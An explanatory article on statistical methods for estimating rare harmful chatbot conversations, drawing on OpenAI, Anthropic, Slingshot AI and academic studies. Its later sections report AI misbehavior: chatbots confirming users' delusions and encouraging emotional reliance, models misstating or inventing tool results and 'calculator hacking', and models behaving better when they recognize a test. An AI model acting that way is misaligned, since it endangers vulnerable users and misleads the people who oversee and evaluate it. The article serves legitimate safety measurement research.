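# Rare harmful chatbot conversations at the scale of millions of users: measuring them, flagging them and deciding what to do

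## What the rates are, and how a small percentage becomes a large number

In a very small share of conversations with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, a user writes about suicide, describes delusions or plans violence, or the chatbot gives a reply that makes such a situation worse. The largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so even a tiny percentage can correspond to a great many people. If a chatbot handles a hundred million conversations a day, a problem that appears in one conversation in ten thousand occurs ten thousand times a day. Developers and regulators need to know exactly what a rate measures to make sensible decisions about such problems.

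The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). About 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15% also show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of real-world relationships. The words "possible" and "potential" are part of the definitions because OpenAI looked for signs in text and nobody examined the users.

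OpenAI (2025) reported on its developer conference page that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the technology newsletter Platformer, the column *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplies the rates by this audience to get 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond to the chatbot.

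The audience has grown since. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. By September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to a "collective" 1.2 billion users, which may include users of products besides ChatGPT.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users |
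|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that only the number of users changed, which is doubtful. OpenAI has released newer models, and the several hundred million additional users may differ from the earlier ones. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods, and that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

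The rows also can't be added together, because some users show more than one kind of sign. The share of weekly users in at least one group is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all. At 800 million users, that is 1.2 million to about 3 million people.

Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Anthropic has described a classifier (an automated system, often a language model, that labels whether a conversation contains a given problem) that scans Claude conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and displays a banner with crisis resources. In that account, Anthropic gave test scores but no figure for the share of users affected. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that no such data were publicly available for Google's Gemini as of May 2026.

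*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups, used language models to label 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed markers of severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At an assumed hundred million conversations a day, that would be roughly 300,000 daily. This rate should not be read as a correction of OpenAI's figures, because it covers a broader category and a different product, and it counts conversations rather than people.

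### Distress, a bad reply and harm

OpenAI's published percentages estimate the share of weekly users who show distress. They don't measure how often ChatGPT responds badly to those users or how often harm follows.

Journalists have often confused the three. Futurism's *By the Numbers* described users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania as people who may be experiencing "AI psychosis", a popular term for psychosis that chatbot use brings on or worsens. This presented a condition of the user as an effect of the product. The article also put the number of people confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, which is twice 0.15% of 800 million and the same as the suicide and attachment groups combined. Arise News' *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis* counted suicidal thoughts among the signs behind the 0.07%, and wrote of hundreds of thousands of people potentially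 "experiencing distress through interactions with the AI model". OpenAI's estimates cannot support that reading, because many of these people may have been in distress before they started using the chatbot.

The relation between the three events is a product of probabilities. Write D for distress, B for a bad reply and H for harm, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(D and B and H) = P(D) × P(B | D) × P(H | D and B)

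The published rate of 0.15% is consistent with very different amounts of harm. Among 800 million weekly users, it means that 1.2 million people show distress in a week. The share of them who get a bad reply, and the share of those who come to harm because of it, are invented here. If the shares are 5% and 1%, 60,000 people get a bad reply and 600 are harmed. If they are 0.5% and 0.1%, six people are harmed, and if they are 30% and 5%, 18,000 are.

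The formula's middle factor has to be the rate of bad replies among people in distress, which may be far above the chatbot's average rate, particularly if its behavior gets worse over a long conversation. The last factor has to be only the risk the chatbot adds, because some people in a crisis come to harm whatever a chatbot writes. The formula also leaves out users who showed no detectable sign of distress beforehand and whose troubles began with the chatbot's replies.

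OpenAI has published changes in the middle factor, P(B | D), but not its level. It estimated that its October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and by about 80% where users were emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Among 1.2 million people, the first would leave 84,000 with a bad reply each week and the second 8,400. OpenAI's scores on hard test prompts don't give the missing level, because the company chose prompts that were likely to produce failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later paper by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), measures misbehavior in real conversations, but as a share of all sampled conversations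 and by grading only the final reply, so its rates are not P(B | D) either.

The middle factor also depends on whose judgment is used to decide what counts as a bad reply. When OpenAI had clinicians grade responses to serious mental health situations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with US users seeking support about them. They first applied OpenAI's 0.15% to estimated US users of all the main chatbots, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied failure rates from OpenAI's hard tests and got 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the share of these conversations that went badly fell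 from 60% to a third, but the number that went badly rose by two thirds.

Separating exposure from harm per exposure is the right approach, and the example shows how a product can become safer per use while total harm rises. The totals are unreliable, though. OpenAI states that error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic, so 4 million is probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than absolute numbers because a stable bias cancels out. Here, the bias would cancel out only if the hard tests exaggerated the failures of older and newer models by the same factor, and nobody can check that from the published data.

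Chat logs provide more direct evidence that the second event happens. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations submitted by people who reported psychological harm. All of them had encountered a chatbot that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. When users talked about suicide or violence, the chatbots often but not always discouraged them. The logs exclude users whose similar conversations ended well, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

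Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring all three events in the same week of traffic. Besides the one conversation in 300 with severe vulnerability, they found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076%. The label covers conversations in which the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or presents fabricated information. In 0.048%, they found signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user taking real-world action on a false belief. At a hundred million conversations a day, these rates correspond to about 300,000, 76,000 and 48,000 of them.

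The 0.048% includes cases where the potential for distortion was only moderate, so we can't conclude from the three numbers that nearly two thirds of the severe cases ended in a real distortion. The vulnerable users also aren't necessarily the ones whose beliefs the chatbot confirmed. And a false belief, even one acted on, may not lead to an injury or a hospital stay. However, Sharma and colleagues say their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice seldom go back to tell it so.

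### Users, conversations and messages

A rate depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, even without a plan. The user rate is higher because one such message is enough to count a user, while all the ordinary messages people send during the week lower the message rate. The gap would be wider if both rates used the same definition, because the message rate currently uses the broader one.

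A problem's share of conversations also depends on what else people use the product for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. If programmers doubled their use and everyone else's stayed the same, the total number of conversations would rise by 40%. The share affected by a problem found only in personal conversations would then fall by more than a quarter, even though just as many people were in trouble. A company that reports only this share can therefore show an improvement that comes entirely from increased use by programmers.

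The unit of a rate also includes the time period. A weekly share of users is different from a yearly share, and many calculations go wrong in converting one to the other.

### Repeated exposure

If an event has probability p on each occasion, and the occasions are independent of each other, the probability that it happens at least once in n occasions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has probability p on each occasion, the chance that it never happens in n occasions is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A risk that is trivial per conversation can therefore look substantial for a regular user. If p is one in ten thousand, someone who has a thousand conversations, or about three a day for a year, has a 9.5% chance of at least one event.

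For OpenAI's suicide figure, where p is 0.15% and n is 52 weeks, the formula gives 7.5% of users in a year, or 60 million people out of a constant 800 million. If the same people show these signs every week, the yearly share is still 0.15%, or 1.2 million people. The weekly rate is compatible with both answers, which differ by a factor of fifty. If two thirds of each week's cases were the same people all year and the other third were a new random selection each week, the yearly share would be about 2.7%.

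The independence assumption is almost certainly false here, as OpenAI's own figures suggest. The company used the same description of psychosis and mania for both its figures, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Assume, for illustration, that the average user sends 30 messages a week. If the signs appeared in messages at random, the formula would predict them in 0.30% of users. The reported share is less than a quarter of that, which would mean that each affected user sent about four such messages on average. The two figures are consistent with independence only if the average user sends around seven messages a week.

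There are good reasons to expect such clustering. Mania and suicidal crises last longer than one message. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the patterns of reality distortion they identified grew more intense as a conversation went on, so one bad turn makes another more likely. Use is also uneven. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average doesn't show that this small group has many times the exposure of the typical teenager.

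When bad conversations cluster among a few users, the formula overstates how many people are affected and understates how many bad conversations each of them has. Suppose 10,000 users each have 100 conversations a year, and 100 of those million conversations go badly. If the bad conversations were independent, about 99 or 100 different people would have at least one, and nearly all of them would have only one. If ten people instead had ten each, the formula would overstate the number of people affected by a factor of ten and imply that each had about one bad conversation rather than ten. The rate per conversation is one in ten thousand in both cases, so to tell them apart, a developer has to link conversations to the same user over time and report how many people account for the total.

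### Terms for a classifier's results

No one reads a hundred million conversations a day, so estimates at this scale depend on classifiers, which miss some real cases and flag some conversations that don't contain the problem. The table below uses invented numbers for a million conversations, 100 of which actually contain the problem.

| | Problem present | Problem absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 |
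| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all conversations in which the problem is present, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100. In a real example, Sharma and colleagues' first screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign they were looking for, so it lost slightly more than one in ten before the main labeling.

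Specificity is the share of conversations without the problem that the classifier leaves unflagged, which here is 998,900 of 999,900, or 99.9%. The false positive rate is the other 0.1%, which it flags by mistake. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases. Here it is 90 of 1,090, or about 8%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. Because harmless conversations far outnumber flagged ones, 92% of the flags in this table are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 0.1%. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

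In the table, the classifier flags 0.109% of conversations, which is eleven times the true prevalence. The percentages at the start of this section could be inflated in the same way. OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases, but it does not give the sensitivity or precision behind its estimates, or state whether it corrected them for classifier errors. If the 0.07% is an uncorrected share of flagged users, a false positive rate of just 0.05% among users would account for most of it.

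## Estimating a very low rate from real conversations

To estimate how often a problem occurs, a developer has to define it, draw a random sample of real conversations, label them, correct for labeling errors and report an interval rather than a single number. This is fairly easy when the problem is common. When it affects at most one conversation in a thousand, an ordinary sample contains almost no real cases, and a classifier's false alarms can outnumber them.

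### Defining the event and drawing the sample

A definition has to specify the unit being counted, the time period and what the labelers may look at. "The chatbot handled a suicidal user badly" is too vague, because two labelers would apply it differently. "The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and neither the chatbot nor the app offered crisis resources" is clear enough to count. It is also narrower, because it misses bad replies that include a hotline number.

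Unlike complaints and user reports, a random sample gives every conversation a known chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of its views that go to prohibited content. They found that this share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some users don't report content they went looking for.

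Ratings have the same weakness. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of these with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or only the group of users who leave ratings had changed.

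### What it means to find no cases

Suppose a team labels n random conversations and finds no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no cases satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n when a sample of n contains no cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

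The table shows what the rule implies for a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day. The last column gives the sample needed to find about 96 cases, enough to measure the rate to within 20% of its value.

| Rate | Sample with no cases that supports "below this rate" | Cases a day at this rate | Sample needed to measure this rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1 million | 9,500 |
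| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10,000 | 960,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 100 | 96 million |

A team that reads 3,000 conversations and finds nothing therefore can't rule out almost 100,000 cases a day. The bound also assumes that every label is correct and that the conversations are independent. If many of the 3,000 come from the same few users, the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

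Upper bounds are also a poor way to compare products. If one company finds no cases in 300 conversations and another finds none in 3,000, their bounds are 1% and 0.1%, but the difference comes entirely from sample size. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against such comparisons and adds that combining several of these bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies.

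### Correcting for labeling errors

Few teams can pay clinicians to read 96,000 conversations, so a language model does most of the labeling. The share it flags is not the true rate, but the true rate can be calculated from that share with simple algebra if the model's sensitivity and specificity are known. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models.

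Flagged conversations are either true cases that the classifier caught or harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for it gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

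If the true rate is 0.1%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.5%, the classifier flags 0.09% of conversations correctly and 0.4995% by mistake, or about 0.59% in all. Using 0.59% and the correct specificity in the formula gives 0.1%. But if the team believes specificity is 99.6%, it gets 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If it believes specificity is 99.4%, it gets an impossible rate of −0.01%.

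Errors in sensitivity matter much less than errors in the false positive rate, because the numerator subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged rate, and the two are almost equal when the event is rare. If the team believes that sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate only rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest, where the labeling model's instructions are designed primarily to keep the false positive rate low.

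Some analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of scientific peer review. A reader who sees only the zero could conclude that the problem is absent, when the data were too weak to measure it. A classifier that flags nothing can mislead readers in the same way. In part of the data for *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, the automated judge flagged no defects. The paper concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

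The interval around a corrected estimate has to include the uncertainty about the classifier. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance. Write f for the flagged rate, r for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of conversations the model labels, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of human-labeled conversations without and with the problem:

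variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Running the model on more conversations costs little money and shrinks the first term to almost nothing, but it leaves the other two unchanged. At a true rate of 0.1%, the factor r² is one in a million, so nearly all the human labels should go to conversations without the problem. In the example above, the best split is about 235 to one.

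Even then, people would have to label about 76,000 harmless conversations to measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, and the corrected rate would still range from about 0.04% to 0.16%. If they instead labeled 76,000 random conversations and counted the harmful ones, they would find about 76 and could report a rate of 0.08% to 0.12%. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model estimate is more precise than human labels alone, and for an event this rare it is clearly less precise.

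A high agreement score doesn't solve the problem either. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) compared a language model's labels for psychological risk factors in chatbot responses with those of one human annotator, and the two agreed on 92.4% of 2,959 labels. Because positives were rare, the researchers gave the annotator a balanced sample, and the paper warns against expecting the same accuracy in the whole population. If the harmless conversations in such a sample are unusually hard to tell from real cases, the team will underestimate specificity in ordinary traffic and overcorrect, as in the 99.4% example.

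The correction also assumes that error rates are the same throughout the data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models labeling online discussions made mistakes that depended on the structure of the exchange, such as labeling a reply an escalation because it addressed someone as "you". Correcting for average error rates did not fix the resulting conclusions. The paper did not find this bias in chatbot dialogues, but its advice to check labels separately in different parts of the data applies to them too.

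### Stratified sampling

A better use of the same human labels is to divide the conversations into groups, or strata, by how likely they are to contain the problem, and have people label a random sample from each. With two strata, flagged and unflagged, the estimate is

true rate = (share flagged × rate of true cases among flagged) + (share unflagged × rate of true cases among unflagged)

People measure both rates directly, so the team doesn't have to assume any value for specificity.

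In a million conversations with the error rates used above, the classifier flags 5,895, of which 900 are true cases, and misses 100 true cases among the other 994,105. Suppose people label 2,000 flagged conversations and 8,000 unflagged ones. They find about 305 true cases in the flagged sample, so flagged true cases make up between 0.08% and 0.10% of all conversations. If they find none in the unflagged sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit for missed cases of about 0.04% of all conversations. The overall rate is then between 0.08% and 0.14%. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten true cases and give a range of 0.05% to 0.18%.

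Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so a team needs to check it too. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes such a check on discussions among software developers. A language model labeled each conversation, and a second program selected the labels most likely to be wrong so that people could review them. To look for errors missed by this selection, reviewers read 4,800 of the unselected conversations that the model had labeled non-toxic. Four were toxic, or 0.083%, with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%.

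The paper calls this 0.083% a false negative rate, but it is the share of non-toxic labels that were wrong, not the share of toxic conversations that the model missed. That figure would be negligible for a common problem, but if the problem occurred in only 0.1% of conversations, the model would have missed most of the cases.

Pinterest uses a more flexible version in daily production, in which each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item that was fifty times as likely to be chosen counts a fiftieth as much. A small minimum weight gives even items with very low scores a chance of selection. At the same labeling budget, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times as high as in samples weighted by views alone.

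A company can keep changing its classifiers without biasing this method's estimate, though with a less accurate risk score it needs more labels for the same precision. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the score much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but moved the estimate by less than 0.3% of its value. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the interval. When they raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection dominated the estimate.

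Language models still assign the final labels at Pinterest, so labeling errors remain. The company checks the labels against human judgments on a random subset of each day's sample, and normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It treats sudden increases as suspect until it has relabeled the sample, because at low rates labeling errors mostly push the estimate up. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can assess only the method.

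### Bounding missed cases at a mental health app

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied several of these ideas to Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. They looked for conversations about suicide or self-injury in which the user received no crisis resources, either from the chatbot or from a banner displayed by a separate safety classifier.

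A language model judged each conversation four times. In September, the team followed up all 576 conversations that the model had flagged at least once. The safety classifier had already caught 300 of them, and psychologists reviewed the other 276. They confirmed suicidal or self-injury content in 45, and in 42 of those the chatbot itself had given crisis resources. The psychologists could not sustain this volume of review, so in December the team followed up only the 224 conversations flagged at least three times. Psychologists reviewed 68 of these and confirmed 35, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all 35.

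All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user who had received crisis resources a week earlier. Three failures among 800 flagged conversations is 0.38%, but that rate excludes any failures in conversations the judge didn't flag.

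To look for failures outside that group, clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's labels. Six contained suicidal or self-injury content. The judge had flagged those six and five others, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate.

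That bound can't rule out that a large part of the users at risk received nothing, because it is a share of all conversations, only about 1% of which contained suicidal or self-injury content. If the chatbot failed 39% of such users, six successes out of six would still happen 5% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the random sample can detect only failures that are reasonably common.

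They also give a much lower estimate. The judge caught six out of six cases, so the 95% interval for its catch rate is 54% to 100%. At those rates, the three known failures imply between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations, or 0.015% to 0.028%. This assumes that the judge catches failures as reliably as other cases, but it may well miss a disclosure indirect enough that both the chatbot and the safety classifier missed it.

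The audit also shows how fragile the Rogan-Gladen correction is in practice. The judge's specificity was 99.2% in the random sample, with a 95% interval from 98.1% to 99.7%. In December it flagged 2.24% of conversations. Assuming perfect sensitivity, the corrected share with suicidal or self-injury content is 1.4% at a specificity of 99.2%, but ranges from 0.35% to 1.9% across the interval. The clinicians' count of six in 600 gives almost the same range, 0.4% to 2.2%, without any correction. On a general chatbot, where such content is rarer, a sample of 600 conversations would be even less informative. At a prevalence of 0.01%, it would have a 94% chance of containing no cases.

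Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth author's research. The transcripts are not public, for privacy reasons. The blinded review reduces the risk of bias, but an outside group would have to repeat the audit on its own sample to settle the matter. People who agree to share their data may also differ from other users.

### A large sample with uncertain labels

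The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, with a huge sample and little human checking. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven measures. They reported severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations.

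With that many cases, the sampling error is small, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. The interval doesn't account for labeling errors, which could be much larger. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, about 1,100 cases would be false, almost the entire total.

The validation was too small to exclude this. One person rated 50 conversations on the seven measures, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one severity level in 96%. Even if it had made no false "severe" ratings of reality distortion in those 50 conversations, by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as 6%. The researchers also chose the 50 from conversations that users had rated and included extra severe cases, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary traffic.

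Agreement within one level is a particularly weak test for a rate of severe cases, because it counts a moderate conversation labeled severe as a success. Sharma and colleagues' more detailed analysis covered 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so moderate cases outnumbered severe ones by at least five to one. If a human had moved one in ten of the moderate cases up to severe, the severe total would have risen by about half.

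The screening step causes errors in the other direction, since it misses about 12% of the moderate and severe cases. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion, the rate would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%. The 12% estimate comes from comparing one model with another, so it leaves out cases that both would miss. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

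These ratings concern potential harm. The researchers also checked the conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs of actual effects. Besides the 0.048% with an actual distortion of beliefs, 0.018% of all conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it.

They used only a handful of positive examples to check the classifiers that detect actual effects. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. They are right that the false positive rate must be low, since a classifier that flags 0.048% of conversations can't have a false positive rate much above that. But a false positive rate of 0.048% would be enough to account for every detection.

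### When the label depends on the user

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) show in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* that a careful reader can't always label a conversation correctly, although everything so far assumes that they could. They collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and identified 15,555 about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. They gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted 3 or below as high-risk.

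By that standard, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country, and more than half the users with health conversations had at least one that was high-risk. The most common failures included wrong or harmful advice and not referring the user to a professional. These problems are common enough to measure without the methods above. A random sample of a few hundred health conversations would give a useful estimate, and a false positive rate of 0.5% would hardly affect it. High-risk health conversations made up about 1.7% of all the donated conversations, which is still more than twenty times the rate of severe reality distortion potential in the Claude study.

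For 5,657 conversations, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could then give the judge a profile of the user built from that person's earlier conversations, with details such as chronic illnesses and mental health problems. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, including a rise from 29% to 44% in India. The judge now rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as high-risk, and 6% to 10% of those that had looked high-risk as safe. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because fasting or heavy lifting can be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

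The exact numbers are uncertain. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and conversations with a usable profile were riskier than average to begin with. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete failure in each, but nobody looked for dangerous replies that the judge had rated safe. No clinicians checked the ratings that used a profile, and a list of someone's illnesses might make a language model more cautious than a doctor would be.

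The Rogan-Gladen correction and stratified sampling can't fix this kind of error, because human labelers who see only the conversation would make the same mistake. The definition of the event therefore has to specify whether labelers see the user's history. If they do, the developer has to read and retain more sensitive information about its users.

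## Forecasting a rare failure before a model is released

Developers can estimate how often a model fails from a random sample of real conversations, but only once people are using it. Before a new model is released, they usually rely on safety tests instead, and ordinary safety tests don't measure how often a failure would happen in real use.

### Why hard prompts don't give a rate

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and tested it on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also reported that its score on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations rose from 27% to 92%.

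The remaining 9% comes from deliberately hard conversations, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests "are not representative of average production traffic". Suppose a model fails in 50 of 10,000 conversations about suicide, and testers pick out the 500 hardest, which include 45 of the failures. The model then fails 9% of the test but only 0.5% of all 10,000 conversations. Applied to the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the 9% rate would mean 108,000 people with a bad reply, while the 0.5% rate would mean 6,000.

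Hard tests can also mislead about whether a model has improved. Williams and colleagues compared test results for successive GPT-5 models with the rates of the same failures in real ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on hard self-harm prompts fell from 7.2% to 1.3%, but the rate in real traffic fell only from 5.5 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies.

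The self-harm comparison suggests that hard tests exaggerate some models' failures by a larger factor than others', although it is rough because the GPT-5.1 rate corresponds to only about 11 cases. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that the factor was the same for every model when they compared 2024 with 2025.

### Replaying real conversations with the new model

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, uses a random sample of real conversations instead of hard prompts. It has five steps:

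1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for every kind of misbehavior on the list, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
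5. After release, grade real replies from the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, which some people may prefer for talking about suicide. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. The table shows the rates for six of these kinds, per 100,000 replies.

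| Kind of failure | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
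| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold across all the releases it studied. Some forecasts were very good. For example, the simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. Replayed conversations also don't look like tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% to 100% of the ordinary tests OpenAI tried.

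The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI had hard prompts for that type. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases the hard prompts got wrong involved extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the tests could not detect any change. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the other nine retrospectively.

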